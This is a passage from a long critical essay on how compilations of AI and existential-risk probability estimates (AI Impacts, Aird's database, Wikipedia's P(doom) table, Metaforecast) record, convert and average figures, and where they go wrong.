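Aird left the cell blank for Frank Tipler's prediction, which had no number. AI Impacts had dealt with many similarly vague statements in an older project, its edited version of a MIRI dataset of public predictions about when human-level AI would arrive. For each prediction, it recorded the earliest year by which the speaker seemed to think human-level AI more likely than not, the latest year by which they seemed to think it less likely than not, or both. For example, a claim that AI will exist by 2040 gives 2040 as the earliest year, and a claim that it won't exist before 2030 gives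 2030 as the latest year. This method records only what a statement supports, without inventing a percentage. The risk table has no equivalent, so a firm statement without a number has to be given one or left out.

### Wildeford's private figure

Peter Wildeford's entry is 0.22 for "X-risk, including several scenarios", and the source is "Slack channel & private conversation". It is the only row in the table whose source readers can't look up. AI Impacts defines its last column in terms of a person's latest public estimate, so a private conversation shouldn't count.

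The argument for including the 0.22 is that AI Impacts knew Wildeford's published figures were out of date. The list of scenarios further down the same page gives a total of 25.2% for AI, and AI Impacts warns that he has updated his estimate since publishing it. Quoting a figure he has abandoned would be worse than quoting one nobody can check. But the 0.22 has no breakdown, so readers can't tell which scenario or scenarios he revised.

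The old list is also slightly inconsistent. Its thirteen scenarios are supposed to cover everything that could happen this century, so their probabilities should add up to 100%, but they add up to 100.5%. Although the extra half a percentage point hardly matters for the rogue AI scenarios at the top, it is more than the combined probability of the last five scenarios, which include both routes to extinction through nuclear war.

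### Multiplying steps and adding scenarios

The table has no method column. AI Impacts explains below it that people most commonly describe a model of the risk, give each part a probability and calculate the total. Others list scenarios and add up the probabilities of the bad ones, and some give a number without explaining it. AI Impacts says that Nate Soares and Lifland used Carlsmith's model and that several others, whom it doesn't name, used similar ones.

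Carlsmith's model has six steps, each conditional on the ones before it.

| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build advanced AI that plans and acts strategically | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
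| Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, with effects on the scale of $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers almost all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Because the steps are visible, readers can see where Carlsmith and Ord disagreed. Ord reached 10% by multiplying a 50% chance of superhuman AI this century by a 20% chance of losing control of the future if it arrives. Carlsmith put the chance that powerful AI becomes feasible by 2070 at 65%. Dividing his overall estimate of 5.1% by 65% gives about an 8% chance of catastrophe if it does. He therefore thought powerful AI was more likely than Ord did, but much less likely to end in disaster, though they had somewhat different systems in mind.

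A reader who now regards the first two steps of the model as settled, and changes nothing else, gets 9.9%. That is nearly Carlsmith's revised figure, but AI Impacts gives no reason for his revision, and he may well have changed other steps.

Multiplying probabilities makes moderate disagreements look huge. Giving each of the six steps 61% would produce Carlsmith's total, while Soares's figure of 77% for the same event would require an average of about 96% per step. A long chain therefore tends to produce low totals, because few people will assign 96% to six steps in a row, even when the steps are closely connected. A list of scenarios can instead raise the total, because it invites the unpacking bias that Sandberg and Bostrom warned about. This difference in method could explain part of the gap between Carlsmith's and Wildeford's estimates.

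Part of the gap also comes from what each estimate covers. AI Impacts labels both as total AI risk, but Carlsmith's covers only AI systems that seek power against their makers' intentions. Wildeford's 25.2% also includes 4.2% for people who take over the world using AI and 7% for a future built on the abuse of animals or digital minds. His two rogue AI scenarios add up to 14%, and his estimate runs to 2100, thirty years later than Carlsmith's. For the risk they both considered, Wildeford's estimate is closer to three times Carlsmith's than five.

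Carlsmith's model also offered the best chance to collect properly comparable figures. A reply to *Questions on databases of AI Risk estimates* links to a spreadsheet of the estimates that reviewers of his report gave for its individual steps. In the AI Impacts table, only Soares has a row for the same event and deadline, and it gives just his total. The other AI rows differ from Carlsmith's in the event, the deadline or both.

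### How recent the "most recent" figures are

Of the 15 figures marked "Yes", ten date from 2022 or earlier, and six of those from 2020 or earlier. AI Impacts records only the last edit to the whole page, so readers can't tell when anyone last checked a particular person's entry.

Paul Christiano's row was out of date before the editing stopped. It gives his "made up" 10% from 2019, with a "Yes". In April 2023, seven months before the last edit, Christiano published *My views on "doom"*, which gives a 22% chance of an AI takeover, a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of people building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and a 46% chance that humanity has irreversibly messed up its future by then. He wrote the post partly because people were confusing such figures with one another. Updating the row would mean picking one of the three figures or adding three rows,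 but the column allows only one best guess per person. The takeover figure is probably the nearest match, because his 2019 answer concerned the failure to align AI.

Yudkowsky and Soares later argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligent AI, if anyone builds it, is all but guaranteed to kill everyone, and that the way out is a global ban. This agrees with Yudkowsky's "~1", including its unstated condition that someone builds superintelligent AI. Soares's 77% covers everything that could happen by 2070, including governments stopping the technology, so the book doesn't directly replace it. But a reader who took the 77% as his estimate of the risk if someone builds superintelligent AI would underestimate his pessimism.

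Gleave now runs the research organisation FAR.AI. The description of *Full-Stack AI Safety*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode with him, calls his perspective "cautiously optimistic" and says he thinks AI able to outcompete people on its own might not arrive until around 2040. These views are hard to reconcile with a best guess of 30–40% for a very bad outcome, though a compiler can't convert them into a risk figure.

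## Wikipedia and other public tables of P(doom)

AI Impacts lists Paul Christiano's estimate as 10%, and Wikipedia's *P(doom)* lists it as 50%. The 10% comes from his 2019 interview. For the 50%, Wikipedia's editors cited a May 2023 story in *The Independent*, which appeared a few days after he published his newer estimates. The two figures are almost four years apart and describe different events. Someone who looked at only one of the tables would not learn of the other figure.

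### What the Wikipedia table records

By autumn 2026 the table had 39 names, with columns for the person's name, photograph, figure, date, notes and reference. The notes mostly gave the person's job, such as "Co-founder of Ethereum" or "American live streamer and political commentator". The table had no columns for the event being estimated, the deadline, any conditions or the method. The date column was a recent addition, missing from the March 2026 copies, and nine of its cells were empty.

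The article does explain that P(doom) is ambiguous about which scenarios count as doom, what period the probability covers and what it assumes. Editors have started to deal with this in footnotes. There were five in March 2026 and 13 by autumn, some of them very informative. Together with the headlines of the cited sources, they show how much the event varies:

| Person | Figure | Event |
|---|---|---|
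| 15, founder of the website 15.ai | <1% | Humans are extinct by 2100 because of AI |
| Evan Hubinger, alignment lead at Anthropic | >10% | Human extinction within a decade of 2026 |
| Paul Christiano | 50% | Humanity has irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building powerful AI |
| Holden Karnofsky, formerly of the funder Open Philanthropy | 10–90% | AI takeover, supposing that transformative AI arrives very soon |
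| Geoffrey Irving, a computer scientist who has worked at the UK's AI Safety Institute | 50% | Doom, if anyone creates superintelligence |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | Things go "really, really badly" |

A commenter under *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* said their biggest problem with the term was that it could mean an AI takeover, human extinction, extinction caused by a takeover, or the loss of all value. They still thought that people working to prevent a takeover should have a rough probability of one and consider how it changes with circumstances, such as whether the leading company has a three-year lead over its rivals. The table has no column for estimates that depend on circumstances in this way.

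The most carefully specified row belongs to 15, one of the least famous people on the list. A footnote gives the event and the deadline. According to the footnote, the figure also takes expected human intervention into account, a detail that Aird's database usually lacked.

### Who gets a row

The article has no written inclusion rule, but two conditions explain most of the rows. The figure must have a published source, and the person must be well known. In the 2025 and March 2026 copies, the table is headed "Notable P(doom) values". On Wikipedia, "notability" is the test for whether a subject deserves its own article, and it requires significant coverage in reliable, independent sources.

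Changes between copies fit this rule. The June 2025 copy of *P(doom)* has rows for Eli Lifland, a forecaster who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, and Paul Crowley, a computer scientist at Anthropic. Both rows were gone by March 2026. Later additions include Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, and Destiny, a live streamer. The copies don't include editors' reasons for these changes, so fame may not explain all of them.

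The "published" condition is loose enough to include tweets, which are the source for the physicist Max Tegmark (above 90%) and for Emad Mostaque, a co-founder of Stability AI (50%). It would exclude a private conversation like the one behind Wildeford's entry in AI Impacts.

This selects people for their fame rather than for the work behind their estimates. Joseph Carlsmith, who published a six-step calculation that readers can dispute line by line, has no row, nor do Rohin Shah and Katja Grace. Selecting for fame is reasonable for an encyclopedia, because readers want to know what prominent people think, but it makes the table a poor guide to the best available estimates.

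Many of the figures also come from sources that specialise in collecting them. In March 2026, seven of the table's thirty or so rows cited one of two 2023 articles about P(doom), in *Fast Company* and *The New York Times*. Kevin Roose, who wrote the *Times* article, has since been added to the table (5–15%). Four of the rows in the autumn version cite Doom Debates, a show on which Liron Shapira questions guests about AI risk. Destiny's 5% comes from an episode titled "Destiny Raises His P(Doom) At The End". The reference points to fifteen seconds near the hour mark, so the 5% is presumably his estimate after an hour of argument. The table doesn't include his earlier figure.

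### Following four entries to their sources

**Dario Amodei** has an entry of 10–25%, dated 17 September 2025. It cites an Axios story from that day, whose headline includes the quotation "There's a 25% chance that things go really, really badly" but no 10% figure. In the 2025 copies, the entry had the same range but cited Roose's article and an October 2023 tweet in which Shapira, not Amodei, reported it. Editors seem to have replaced the sources and kept the old number, so a range from 2023 now has a date from 2025. Amodei may still have held that range, but the new headline suggests that 25% alone would be a better entry. "Really, really badly" could also cover outcomes well short of an existential catastrophe.

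The table lists **Elon Musk** at "c. 10–30%" with no date. It cites a 2024 *Business Insider* story whose headline has him saying that there "could be" a 20% chance that AI "destroys humanity", and that "we should do it anyway". The 20% is in the middle of the range, so perhaps an editor combined several of his remarks and cited only one, but no footnote explains the range. The table also omits the headline's "could be", which suggests a loose remark.

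Vitalik Buterin's estimate is the easiest to trace. In November 2023 he tweeted, under the heading of existential risk, "My p(doom) is around 0.1", and the August 2025 copy of *P(doom)* lists him at "c. 10%". The table now gives only 12%, from a debate with Shapira on 12 August 2025. He may not have changed his mind, since "around 0.1" is vague enough to include 12%, but someone comparing the two versions would think he had become slightly more worried. AI Impacts would have kept both figures and marked the more recent one.

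Marc Andreessen, the venture capitalist, is listed at 0%, with a citation to "Among the A.I. Doomsayers", a 2024 article in *The New Yorker*. He was probably dismissing the question, since a literal probability of zero would mean that doom is impossible and that no evidence could change his mind. The software engineer Grady Booch is listed at "c. 0%", and a footnote explains that he compared doom to all the oxygen in his room moving into one corner and suffocating him. Andreessen's entry has no such footnote, so his estimate looks more careful than Booch's.

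None of the four rows has a footnote on the event, any condition or how the person arrived at the number.

### Errors that editors corrected

The table listed Yoshua Bengio's estimate as 50% from June 2025 or earlier until at least March 2026. It cited a July 2023 story by ABC News in Australia, but in that story Bengio said, "I got around, like, 20 per cent probability that it turns out catastrophic." He reached that figure from several inputs, including a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade and a better than even chance that AI or humans would then turn it against humanity on a large scale. An editor seems to have recorded one of these inputs as his estimate. The table now has 20%, and the footnote quotes the passage.

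The earlier footnote gave only a partial record of the method, but it included both inputs, which was enough for an attentive reader to doubt the 50% in the table. Multiplying the inputs gives a figure above 25%, which is closer to Bengio's 20%.

Editors also changed Holden Karnofsky's entry from 50%, cited to an article in *The Spectator*, to 10–90%, cited to a 2022 post of his own. He wrote in the post that he had little sympathy for anyone who thought the odds of an AI takeover, in the scenario he was discussing, were under 10% or over 90%. That is a statement about which views are reasonable. His own estimate could be 15% or 85%, and readers can't tell from the post which is closer. The new entry is better sourced, but it still isn't an estimate. The footnote largely makes up for this by quoting him in full.

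Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was listed at above 50% in June 2025, later removed, and then listed again at above 0%. The first figure came from a 2016 CNN story that quoted a remark he had made the previous autumn, "I think AI will ...most likely lead to the end of the world." An editor converted "most likely" to ">50%", which Aird had decided not to do for Frank Tipler's prediction. There was more reason for caution with Altman's remark, because it was almost ten years old, CNN had cut words out of it, and the story was about Musk's plan for a robot that does housework.

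According to the footnote, Altman's current ">0%" is based on an October 2025 interview in which he called the risk "big enough to take seriously". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also has ">0%", because he called the risk worth researching very carefully. This coding doesn't invent anything, but it gives almost no information, since nearly everyone except Andreessen would accept it. Readers would learn just as much from a blank cell with the quotation beside it.

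Two entries that editors removed show that a number in the table can represent something other than a forecast. One was for Richard Sutton, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, who was listed at 0% in both 2025 copies. A footnote in the August copy explained that he doesn't consider human extinction necessarily bad. If so, he could think AI is quite likely to cause extinction and still give 0%, because he wouldn't call it doom. Listing him alongside Andreessen, also at 0%, made the two appear to agree about how likely extinction is.

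The other was Roko Mijic, known for a thought experiment about a vengeful AI, who appears in one March 2026 copy of *P(doom)* with "-60%–-50%". A probability can't be negative, but he may have meant that AI makes humanity safer overall by reducing other dangers more than it adds its own. In that case, his figure is a difference between two probabilities, and nobody could sort it or average it with the other estimates.

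### What the ranges and dates mean

About a third of the rows give a range, and the ranges don't all mean the same thing. Aaronson's 5–50% depends on the definition of doom, according to his footnote. The broadest definition covers any scenario in which humans doom themselves and AI helps to cause it. He could be quite sure of his estimate under each definition.

The table gives two figures for Geoffrey Hinton in one cell, both from a question-and-answer session in June 2024. His own impression is above 50%, and his estimate after allowing for other people's views is 10–20%. The table had only the higher figure in June 2025 but had both by August. AI Impacts lost this distinction between a personal impression and an adjusted estimate when it copied Shah's 5%.

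Roman Yampolskiy's entry is "99.9%–99.999999%". The lower number comes from a *Business Insider* headline of June 2024, and the higher one from a tweet three months earlier, in which he linked to a P(doom) page kept by the campaign group PauseAI. The range therefore combines two remarks and does not express his uncertainty. Although it spans less than 0.1 percentage points, the chance of survival ranges from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 million.

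The table lists Yann LeCun, formerly the chief AI scientist at Meta, at "<0.01%", with a footnote quoting his view that doom is less likely than an asteroid wiping us out. If the comparison is all he offered, the number depends on somebody else's estimate of the asteroid risk. Ord estimates that risk at 0.0001% over the next century, which would make LeCun's upper limit a hundred times lower than the one listed.

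The new date column has problems too. Some of its dates record when an editor read the source:

| Person | Date in the table | When the source appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, co-founder of Google DeepMind | 23 May 2025 | 17 May 2011 |
| Marc Andreessen | 19 June 2024 | 11 March 2024 |
| Grady Booch and Dan Hendrycks | 7 December 2023 | 12 July 2023 |
| Toby Ord | 8 October 2023 | 8 October 2023, but the estimate is from 2020 |

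The date for Legg's estimate is the most serious error. He gave "c. 5–50%" in a written interview on LessWrong in 2011, fourteen years before an editor opened the page in May 2025. Readers of the table would take it for the recent opinion of one of the most senior people at Google DeepMind. The dates for Booch and Hendrycks probably come from reading 12/07/2023 as month first. Jan Leike's figure comes from the same *Fast Company* article and has the correct date, 12 July.

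The only footnote that records a revision is for Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. His estimate is above 80%, up from about 20% two years earlier. A table of current figures normally omits such changes.

### The survey above the table

The article's introduction also includes the results of a 2023 survey in which AI researchers estimated the probability that future advances in AI would lead to human extinction, or to similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, within the next 100 years. The mean answer was 14.4% and the median was 5%.

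This sentence includes most of the information missing from the rows. The event is close to an existential catastrophe, the deadline is clear, and everyone answered about the same outcome. It is unclear whether the 2017 survey's estimate in Aird's database was conditional, whereas a probability for the next 100 years should already account for the chance that nobody builds anything dangerous in that time. Reporting both the mean and the median also helps, because the mean is nearly three times as large.

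Half of the survey's respondents gave 5% or less. In the autumn 2026 table, only six of the 39 rows are at 5% or less, while 24 are entirely above 5%. Some of this gap must come from differences in the events and deadlines, since a person who imagines any kind of disaster at any time will give a higher number than someone answering the survey's question. The selection of people probably matters more. Interviewers ask for a P(doom) from people known to worry about doom or to scoff at it, so a researcher who thinks the risk is about 3% and rarely mentions it is unlikely to be quoted.

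Isaac King's post *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) offers another reason. According to a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, the term is ambiguous, does little to persuade anyone and has become a polarising signal of group membership. If people give a number partly to show that they belong to the group that takes AI risk seriously, people outside that group will tend not to give one. The table would then overstate how concerned experts are in general, even if every row were accurate.

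### The Simon Fraser table

A page hosted by Simon Fraser University in Canada, *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, tries to record something about people's reasons. It accompanies *Artificial Intelligence and Human Extinction Risk*, a book by William Leiss and Richard Smith, and draws on interviews, surveys, social media posts and public statements. In June 2026 it divided the people who had given estimates into four groups:

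- "Tractable", for people who think that outside controls on AI will be enough
- "Serious", for those who think people can solve the problem if they work at it
- "Severe", for those who think that outside controls will fall short
- "Near-certain", for those who think that nobody can solve alignment

Each estimate appears on a scale from 0% to 100%, with a range where the person gave one. According to the page, people are grouped by their reasoning about whether external control of AI is enough, and "not the numbers alone". The page doesn't name who assigned the groups, presumably Leiss and Smith, or give the passages on which they based each person's placement.

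The groups record what a person believes about controlling AI, whereas a method tag would record that Carlsmith multiplied six probabilities or that Christiano made up his 10%. The groups are useful because they could show why two people with the same number disagree about what to do. Someone at 20% who thinks control will work if companies try hard enough will want different policies from someone at 20% who thinks control is hopeless but powerful AI is a long way off.

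That second person shows the weakness of the scheme. The page combines a level of probability, "near-certain", with a view about a technical problem, the belief that nobody can solve alignment. Someone can believe that alignment is unsolvable and still put the risk this century at 20%, because governments might ban the technology or researchers might fail to build it, and that person has no obvious group. If the compilers grouped people partly by their numbers, as "not the numbers alone" implies, we should expect the groups to line up with the numbers, and the pattern can't count as evidence that pessimists have a particular kind of argument.

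The page's other innovation is a dot beside anyone with a conflict of interest. The legend defines this as a person who "builds or funds the systems in question". The explanation below the chart covers only people who lead or co-founded companies building frontier AI. A venture capitalist who backed such a company, or an ordinary engineer at one, would get a dot under the first definition but not the second.

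A flag of this kind would improve Wikipedia's table, where readers have to work out the conflict from the job descriptions. It would show, for instance, that both of the people with ">0%" run leading AI companies. Readers still wouldn't know which way to adjust the figures, because the head of an AI company might play down the danger to avoid regulation or play it up to make the company's product sound powerful. The compilers describe the flag as a remark about professional constraints, not an accusation of dishonesty, which seems right. But their definition leaves out people who run safety organisations or write books about extinction, who also have something at stake.

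According to the page, the estimates differ in their conditions, time horizons and definitions of doom, and readers should compare them with caution. However, putting them all on one scale encourages readers to compare them directly.

### The 2008 survey and other estimates on Wikipedia

Wikipedia covers the 2008 Oxford survey in its articles on human extinction and on global catastrophe scenarios, but its main article on global catastrophic risk doesn't give the figures. Both articles report a 5% probability of extinction by superintelligence by 2100, and the one on scenarios adds 2% for engineered pandemics. They therefore keep the event and also the deadline, which the Cambridge table had lost for these hazards. They don't mention that the figures are medians from an informal poll with 13 participants, and they say the survey "estimated" the probability, which makes it sound like a calculation.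 They also omit the survey's best-known result, the 19% for extinction from all causes.

The article on human extinction lists more estimates from other sources, but handles several of them less well. It reports Ord's 1 in 10 for an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI as a risk of extinction, and adds "near-term" to Bostrom's 25%, which had no deadline. It gives the median answer in surveys of AI experts as 5% in 2016, 2% in 2019, 5% in 2022, 10% in 2023 and 15% in 2024. It cites a newspaper article from May 2023 for the later figures, but that article can't have reported a result from 2024. Wikipedia's article on P(doom) gives the 2023 median as 5% rather than 10%.

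Some of the list's estimates look as though an editor calculated them. According to the article, Hinton put the chance of extinction by AI at 10–20% within 30 years, and "also estimated" 50–100% within 150 years. The second estimate has no reference of its own, and it multiplies both the percentages and the number of years by five. Bill Gates's estimate of a 10–15% chance of a natural pandemic in the next four years similarly becomes 65–97.5% over 26 years, with both the percentages and the number of years multiplied by 6.5.

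Multiplying a probability by the number of periods overstates the risk, because a disaster can only happen in a later period if it hasn't already happened in an earlier one. At a constant rate, Hinton's 10–20% over 30 years comes to about 41–67% over 150 years. Simple multiplication eventually makes any risk a certainty, as in the list's item that has scientists giving a 12% chance of a catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 and a 100% chance by 2833. The second date is 833 years after 2000, which is how long it takes to reach 100% by adding 12% per century.

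Aird at least showed his working for the rows he calculated. Here the result appears as Hinton's own estimate, with no source for readers to check.

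## Copying, converting and averaging the compiled figures

The Wikipedia editors who multiplied Hinton's estimate by five were trying to do something reasonable. Anyone who wants to compare or average estimates with different time horizons has to put them on one scale first. The usual formula starts from the chance of survival. If the probability of a catastrophe over *n* years is *p*, the chance of getting through all *n* years is 1 − *p*. If every year is equally dangerous, the chance of getting through a single year is the *n*th root of that, so:

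yearly risk = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/*n*)

risk over a century = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(100/*n*)

The 2008 Oxford survey gave a 19% chance of extinction before 2100, which was 92 years away. The chance of survival is therefore 81%, and the 92nd root of 0.81 is about 0.9977, which gives a constant yearly risk of 0.23%. Over a full century, that rate comes to 20.5%. Dividing 19% by 92 gives 0.21%, which is close enough for most purposes, but division is less accurate for larger probabilities. For a 50% chance over 97 years, division gives 0.52% a year, while taking the root gives 0.71%.

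### Is every year equally dangerous?

Many estimators don't think the risk is constant over time. Ord based his AI estimate partly on a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and hardly anyone would spread that chance evenly from 2020 to 2120.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments, has results that allow a rough test. In 2022 it asked 89 superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records of prediction) and 80 experts to estimate the risk from nuclear weapons by the end of 2030, 2050 and 2100. It asked separately about a catastrophe in which nuclear weapons kill more than 10% of humanity within five years, and about extinction or a fall in the population to below 5,000.

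| Group and event | Median by 2030 | 2100 figure implied by constant risk | Actual median by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, catastrophe | 0.5% | 4.8% | 4% |
| Nuclear experts, catastrophe | 1% | 9.3% | 8% |
| Superforecasters, extinction | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| Nuclear experts, extinction | 0.02% | 0.2% | 0.55% |

Constant risk is a good approximation for catastrophe. For extinction, the kind of event these compilations are mainly about, it gives a figure about seven times too low for the superforecasters and almost three times too low for the experts. Either the forecasters expected nuclear weapons to become much more capable of killing everyone, or people don't handle such small probabilities consistently.

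Converting an old estimate can also change it. 80,000 Hours' *Nuclear weapons* pairs yearly probabilities with cumulative ones, which match a constant yearly risk over about 75 years, roughly the rest of this century. The 2008 survey gave a 30% chance that nuclear wars would kill at least a million people before 2100. *Nuclear weapons* converts this to 0.39% a year, and then to 25.55% for the remaining years. The figure fell because part of the survey's period had passed without such a war, although the respondents hadn't revised their estimate.

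The other rows in that table still concern different events after conversion to a shared time horizon. A 2005 expert survey gives 81.50% for any nuclear attack, and a 2024 Metaculus forecast gives 19.11% for a nuclear exchange.

In September 2020 a commenter called amandango turned the 2008 survey's medians into probability curves for the number of people each hazard might kill, and posted them under Aird's announcement. The survey covered only a million deaths, a billion deaths and extinction, so the commenter had to assume probabilities for other death tolls. The curves left out the possibility of no deaths. For superintelligent AI, the survey's median was a 10% chance of at least a million deaths, so the curve put the other 90% on death tolls between one and a million. Aird guessed that the respondents would have put more probability on zero. The commenter agreed that the curves were probably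 wrong there, but hadn't wanted to make further assumptions.

### One average from eight estimates

The person who altered the May 2020 copy of Aird's sheet wanted a single figure for total risk. This person, who left no name, added columns for the number of years, the probability, the yearly risk, the risk per century and a "subjective quality weighting", and filled them in only for the section on total risk. Eight of its twelve rows produced a figure:

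| Estimator | Probability and period used | Per century | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toby Ord | 17% over 100 years | 17.0% | 1 |
| 2008 Oxford survey | 19% over 92 years | 20.5% | 10 |
| Will MacAskill | 1% over 80 years | 1.25% | 1 |
| John Leslie | 30% over 500 years | 6.9% | 1 |
| Martin Rees | 50% over 97 years | 51.1% | 1 |
| Metaculus | 1% over 80 years | 1.25% | 3 |
| Willard Wells | 0.35% over 1 year | 29.6% | 1 |
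| Fergus Simpson | 0.2% over 1 year | 18.1% | 1 |

The eight estimates have a mean of 18.2% and a median of 17.6%. They include Ord's 17% and the survey's 19%, so the averages don't independently confirm those two figures. The other six estimates range from about 1% to 51%.

The person left the quality weights out of the calculation, so they don't affect the result. Applying them gives 17.5%. The copy gives no reason for the survey's weight of 10. Perhaps the idea was to reward estimates that pool several people's answers, since Metaculus has a 3. But a weight of 10 is more than half of the total, and Sandberg and Bostrom, who ran the survey, had told readers to treat its results with caution.

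Rees's entry influences the mean most because it supplies over a third of the total. Without it, the mean falls to 13.5%. Aird recorded the entry as the odds that "our present civilization on earth" will survive the century. Civilisation could collapse and recover, so the figure belongs with the less extreme outcomes. The entry also gives the chance of survival, whereas most of the others give the chance of disaster. This did not distort the mean because Rees's odds were fifty-fifty, which makes the two chances equal. If Rees had given a 70% chance of survival, copying the number across would have recorded a 70% chance of disaster instead of 30%.

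### The rows that dropped out

Four rows have no converted figure. Bostrom's "probably at or above 25%" and Ord's 50% chance that humanity eventually fulfils its potential have no time horizon, so both had to be excluded. The compiler entered a question mark for Bostrom's horizon, and the spreadsheet returned an error.

The other two estimates could have stayed in the average. Ben Todd's "probably at or above 3%" covers the next century, so it needs no conversion. Whoever calculated the average may have excluded it because it is a lower bound, but the average includes Leslie's "at or above 30%", which is also a lower bound.

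The average leaves out J. Richard Gott's entry because Aird's 5% combined the chance of an early end for humanity with the chance of an unusually long future. The chance of an early end alone, 2.5% within 5,100 years, comes to about 0.05% a century. Gott, Simpson and Wells all make doomsday arguments, and William Poundstone's book on the subject counts Wells among the "Bayesian doomsayers". The average therefore includes two of these arguments, at 18% and 30%, but leaves out Gott's, which gives a figure hundreds of times lower.

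Each of these decisions is easy to defend or dispute, and the result moves with them:

| Change to the eight estimates | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | 17.6% |
| Leave out Rees | 13.5% | 17.0% |
| Add Todd's 3% as a best guess | 16.5% | 17.0% |
| Add Gott's 0.05% | 16.2% | 17.0% |
| Use Metaculus's mean of 8% instead of its median of 1% | 19.3% | 17.6% |
| Assume that all of Leslie's 30% falls in the first century | 21.1% | 19.3% |
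| Leave out Rees, Wells and Simpson | 9.4% | 6.9% |

(Stern's 0.1% a year, which a note in the copy rules out, would have lowered the mean to 17.2%.)

The median looks much more stable than the mean only because the estimates from Ord, Simpson and the survey happen to be close together in the middle. Leaving out three entries lowers the median from 17.6% to 6.9%, below those estimates.

The choice of average matters as much as the choice of entries. The geometric mean of the eight figures, which is the eighth root of their product, is about 10%. People often prefer it for quantities that differ by large factors, because one very high figure can't dominate it. However, it is very sensitive to low figures. Adding Gott's estimate brings it down to 5.6%, and a single zero, like Marc Andreessen's on Wikipedia, would make it zero regardless of the other figures.

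The order of the steps also affects the result. The copy also includes an average of the yearly risks, 0.22%, which converts to 19.9% over a century. Converting first and then averaging gives 18.2%.

The bigger difficulty is that the eight figures estimate different things, so no kind of average would help. CSER advises against combining estimates without carefully reviewing how they might interact. Here, that review would probably have removed enough rows to make an average pointless.

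### Metaforecast turns entries into yes-or-no forecasts

Other people have reused Aird's entries without combining them. Risto Uuk, for instance, told Aird in 2021 that he had found useful sources in the database for a project on existential risk at the Foresight Centre, a think tank at the Estonian parliament. The largest reuse was in Metaforecast, which puts forecasts from many platforms into one format, so each of Aird's entries became a question with two answers. Ord's total risk, for example, is 17% "Yes" and 83% "No".

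The notes are better preserved here than in the AI Impacts table. *Daily commit* (NunoSempere, 2021) contains the data for 16 March 2021. Every entry names the estimator, nearly always with an approximate year, such as "Toby Ord (~2020)", then gives the estimate in Aird's wording, followed by his notes. James Fodor's warning not to take his figures seriously and Ord's remark about orders of magnitude both appear in full. However, one version of the data has no field for the estimator, so its row for unaligned AI gives "~10%" without showing that the figure is Ord's.

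Each entry's figure has to be a single probability, and this requirement caused most of the distortion. Simpson's 0.2% a year is entered as 0.2%, with "per year" in the title. Sorting the entries by probability puts it below MacAskill's 1% for the whole century, although Simpson's estimate implies a risk about fourteen times higher if the annual risk is constant. Lower bounds were also entered as single figures, so "probably at or above 3%" is recorded as 3%.

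"Yes" can mean a good outcome as well as a disaster. For Rees it means that civilisation survives, and for Ord's 50% it means that humanity fulfils its potential. A search for the highest "Yes" figures would therefore return both kinds of outcome.

Ranges were converted to midpoints. Pamlin and Armstrong's 0–10% for AI became 5%, the same figure as in the 2008 survey, the 2017 survey of machine learning researchers and Rohin Shah's estimate. Four rows therefore seem to agree exactly, but Pamlin and Armstrong's matches the others only because its range was averaged.

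Midpoints are even less suitable for ranges that span several orders of magnitude. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimate of the yearly risk from a pandemic was imported as 4 × 10⁻⁵, half the upper end of Aird's range. A copying error had made that upper end a hundred times too high, and the imported estimate depended almost entirely on it.

Three of the AI entries in one version of the data also have plain mistakes:

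| Estimator | Estimate in the description | "Yes" probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ben Garfinkel | 0.1–1% | 5.5% |
| Paul Christiano | 10% | 1% |
| Jaan Tallinn | 33–50% | 4,150% |

These look like misplaced decimal points, so somebody probably typed the numbers in by hand. The last error is harmless because it is obviously wrong (the matching "No" is −4,050%). The other two are worse because they are plausible. Christiano's estimate was at least ten times Garfinkel's, but in the import Garfinkel's is more than five times Christiano's.

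Metaforecast used Metaculus's mean of 8% for human extinction by 2100, while the altered copy of Aird's sheet used the median of 1%. Both figures came from a single cell, where Aird had copied the mean and the median so that readers could choose between them.

The import also merged Aird's sheets. Conditional estimates, such as Shah's 70% for a catastrophe if AI capabilities jump suddenly, are in the same list as unconditional ones, with the condition given only in the title. All of them are labelled "X-risk estimates", although by then the list also included estimates of other things, such as a 50% chance that climate change will cause more suffering than it prevents. Frank Tipler's prediction that humans will be wiped out this century could not be converted to a forecast because Aird had left the estimate blank.

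### Aird's nuclear risk database

Aird's model for a better database was the one he later built for nuclear risk. His slides, *Aggregating & inferring from x-risk estimates*, explain the approach and list common mistakes, including relying on one or two sources, combining estimates of quite different things, giving weak sources the same weight as strong ones, and using only arithmetic means. The altered copy of his sheet contained several of these mistakes, though it did report a median.

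He proposed collecting every relevant estimate and using stated assumptions to convert them all to a few key quantities, such as the yearly probability of any nuclear conflict. He would then perhaps weight the sources and show several averages of the estimates and measures of their spread. He put question marks after the extrapolation, the weights and the statistics, and asked his audience whether the extrapolation was sensible at all.

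The eight rows on nuclear war in his first database show why he wanted more than one average. Converted to risks per century, taking the middle of McIntyre's range and treating Todd's lower bound as a best guess, they run from 0.005% to 25%. The geometric mean is 0.7%, the median is 1.1% and the mean is 4.5%. Denkenberger's 0.29% a year accounts for about 70% of the mean. The mean is about six times the geometric mean, so a reader who saw only one of these averages would not know how much the result depends on which reasonable average is chosen.

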